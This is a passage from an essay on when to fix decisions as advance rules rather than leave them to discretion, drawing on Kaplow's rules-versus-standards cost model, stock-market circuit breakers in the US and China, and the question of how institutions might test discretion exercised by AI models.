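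The argument for fixing rules in advance is strong where people plan around the decision, as they do with bailouts, patents, taxes and trading. It doesn't apply to treating sepsis, because patients don't develop it in the expectation that the hospital will treat them, so a doctor loses nothing by deciding when the case arises.

Committing to a rule also conflicts with the premise that someone will revise it when it fails. In Kydland and Prescott's patent example, the public would be better off if everyone could freely copy an invention once it exists, but a government that kept canceling patents for this reason would soon have few new inventions. A rule that officials can change whenever a change looks useful is hardly a commitment. One compromise is to apply revisions only to future cases. For example, a government can correct a mistake by shortening the life of new patents, without breaking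 its promise to people who have already invented something.

### When a rule is worth the cost of writing

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes a rule, whose content officials settle before people act, from a standard, whose content they settle afterward. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. A rule usually costs more to write because someone has to do the research beforehand, but a standard costs more to use because people have to work out what it requires each time.

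Suppose working out a rule costs *F*, applying it costs *r* per case, and judging a case under a standard costs *s*. For *n* cases, the rule is cheaper if

*n* > *F* / (*s* − *r*).

If a rule costs $200,000 to work out and $100 per case to apply, and individual judgment costs $2,100 per case, the rule is cheaper when there are more than 100 cases. An agency with 1,000 cases would spend $300,000 using the rule and $2.1 million using individual judgment. With only 20 cases, it would spend $202,000 using the rule and $42,000 using individual judgment.

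The calculation also has to include mistakes, because a rule will cover some cases it shouldn't and miss others it should cover. If these errors cost an average of $1,000 per case more than the errors under a standard, the break-even point rises from 100 cases to 200. If they cost $2,000 more per case, the rule isn't worth writing for any number of cases.

Kaplow separates the timing of a decision from its complexity. A rule can contain hundreds of exceptions, and a court can apply a standard crudely. Someone who objects that a rule is too simple may therefore need a more detailed rule rather than a person deciding afterward.

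People can also learn what a rule requires before they act, which is harder with a standard. This is usually an advantage, since a driver who knows the speed limit can obey it. It becomes a problem when people use that knowledge to get around the rule or to act just before it takes effect.

### Traders who can see the threshold coming

Circuit breakers are hard to explain if a rule's value depends on how often it is used. The American one stopped trading only once between 1988 and the start of 2020, so it saved officials very few decisions. It is valuable because all exchanges can stop at the same moment without a meeting, and because traders know in advance what will trigger a halt.

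Knowing the threshold in advance may also make halts more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which investors cannot sell during a halt, whatever news arrives. As prices approach the threshold, holding shares becomes riskier, so investors try to sell before trading stops. Prices then have to fall further to attract buyers, which brings them closer to the threshold, a pattern traders call the magnet effect.

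Vereckey describes how the team checked the model against S&P 500 futures trading between 2013 and 2020. As the market neared the threshold, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. Some of this would probably happen without a circuit breaker, because markets tend to approach the threshold on days with bad news. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found the opposite before the March 2020 halts, when traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading. But it studied only four halts, and its members operate circuit breakers.

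What happened after those halts is not decisive either:

| Date in March 2020 | Trading stopped | Change in the S&P 500 by the close (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 | −7.6 |
| 12 | 9:35:44 | −9.5 |
| 16 | 9:30:01 | −12.0 |
| 18 | 12:56:17 | −5.2 |

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the rule had worked as intended, because prices became less volatile soon after trading resumed. Yet on three of the four days, the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped functioning before the halts and thought it would probably have kept functioning without them. Nobody can observe how those days would have gone without a halt. The exchanges and firms in the group were also partly reviewing their own work.

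China had a much worse experience with its circuit breaker, which took effect on January 4, 2016, the year's first trading day. A 5 percent fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes (Kohlmann, 2016, *China's regulators change rules*), and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. The rule closed the market on the day it took effect and again on January 7. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) reports that the second closure came after 13 minutes of trading. The government suspended the rule that evening, making it the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of China's markets.

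The thresholds seem badly chosen. Chinese share prices normally move more than American ones, so Chen argues that China needed wider limits, but it chose narrower ones. The two thresholds were also so close together that when trading resumed after the first pause, investors knew another fall of about two percentage points would keep them from trading until the next day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilize the market, made prices slower to adjust to new information and contributed to volatility and speculation.

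Investors had reasons to sell besides the circuit breaker. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) reports that a six-month ban on sales by major shareholders was due to expire on January 8. Some analysts expected those shareholders to sell more than a trillion yuan of shares, which gave other investors good reason to sell first. Prices also fell in Hong Kong, where the rule did not apply. According to *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a review by the Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, prices there were down 7 percent for the year by January 7, compared with 12 percent in Shanghai and 15 percent in Shenzhen. The rule probably deepened the fall, but it did not cause all of it.

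These cases complicate the argument for fixing rules in advance. Kydland and Prescott showed that discretion can fail because people anticipate decisions, but China's rule seems to have failed partly for the same reason. Fixing a rule in advance helps only if the designer has thought about how people will behave once they know it.

China's regulators were probably right to withdraw the rule quickly, even though doing so weakened their commitment. Someone watching the market in real time could hardly have fixed the rule by making exceptions, because the rule itself was the problem. The regulators needed to test the thresholds against past price movements beforehand and to have the authority to suspend the rule when it failed.

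### What people still decide

When a system acts too fast for anyone to judge individual cases, people make the important choices before or after it acts. They have to define the system's purpose, which can be difficult. Chen argues that a circuit breaker should prevent panic and a breakdown of trading, not control ordinary price movements. A fall in prices is a poor sign of panic, since prices should fall when the news is bad. He suggests regulators look for more direct evidence of disorderly trading.

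Setting thresholds takes judgment as well as data. The American working group considered lowering the first threshold from 7 to 5 percent but rejected the idea because earlier triggers had been too low. Designers can also limit how much a rule may do. The 7 and 13 percent halts can each happen only once a day, and not after 3:25 in the afternoon, so faulty triggers at those levels would cause at most two short pauses a day. California's decision was similarly limited. It barred Waymo from the roads where its cars had repeatedly failed but let it keep driving on city streets, where the company gives more than half a million rides a week.

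A stopping condition is a result that will make someone switch the system off. It works best if people choose it before the system starts, when nobody has a failure to explain away. After the problems in May, Waymo and the state could have agreed that, for example, two more entries into construction zones would end freeway service. They could still have argued about the number, but before knowing which incidents would count. A stopping condition also commits the company in advance, as Kydland and Prescott recommend, whereas managers who decide after each incident will often find a good reason to continue.

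Reviews are easiest to do well when someone has planned them. American officials had asked for a task force on circuit breakers in late 2019, and it was already meeting when the market crashed early in the pandemic. After studying the halts, the task force recommended that CME let futures prices fall by 7 percent overnight instead of 5, to match the rule for shares. It also recommended that futures trading resume five minutes before share trading, so that investors would have some idea of prices when the stock market reopened. CME made both changes in October 2020. The data systems that carry the halt messages run tests four times a year, and exchanges must take part in at least two.

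A review can miss failures that leave no trace. If a warning leads a nurse to treat a patient, nobody finds out whether the patient would have developed sepsis without treatment. Hospitals can reduce this problem by first running a model silently, recording its predictions without showing them to staff. The reviewers also need power over the system, because if they can only write a report about a faulty rule, there is little reason to assume that someone will revise it.

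### AI models with discretion of their own

Most of the evidence for removing human judgment comes from fixed formulas, such as point scores and regression equations, but many new systems work differently. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its AI models should behave, changed in October 2026 to rely more on broad values, including honesty and avoiding harm. The models must stay within firm boundaries and under human oversight, but OpenAI intends them to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

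A model that follows such principles exercises discretion, because it decides how they apply to each case when the case arises. In Kaplow's terms, it applies a standard rather than a rule fixed in advance, even though a computer makes the decision. Its designers wrote the principles beforehand, but they did not settle what those principles require in situations they never considered.

The studies of formulas don't automatically support using language models. Formulas beat experts largely because they are consistent, but a language model may give different answers when someone rephrases or repeats a question. Updating the model can also change many results at once, even if both versions are equally accurate, as with the two models that scored university applicants.

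The evidence against human discretion does not necessarily apply to AI models, which do not get tired or bored and can consider far more facts than a doctor or judge has time to read. AI systems have outperformed physicians on open-ended cases that no simple formula could handle. They may also weaken the premise that nobody can spot exceptions in time, because a model can read an unusual note in a file long before a person could.

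Cheap AI judgment also changes Kaplow's calculation. In the earlier example, judging a case individually cost $2,100 and applying the rule cost $100, so a rule was worth writing for more than 100 cases. If an AI model could judge each case for $110, the break-even point would rise to 20,000 cases, and cost would be a much weaker reason to fix decisions in advance. But people would still find the model's decisions harder to predict than the results of a rule, and the problem of the flood plain would remain. If an insurer's model could waive a deadline whenever that seemed best for the customer, customers who knew this would have less reason to meet deadlines.

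An institution that wants to rely on a model's discretion needs to test that discretion directly. It could give the model the same cases in several different wordings, add rare facts that ought to change the answer, and compare the results with those of a written rule and of experienced staff. It would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer updated the model, since a good record for one version may not carry over to the next.
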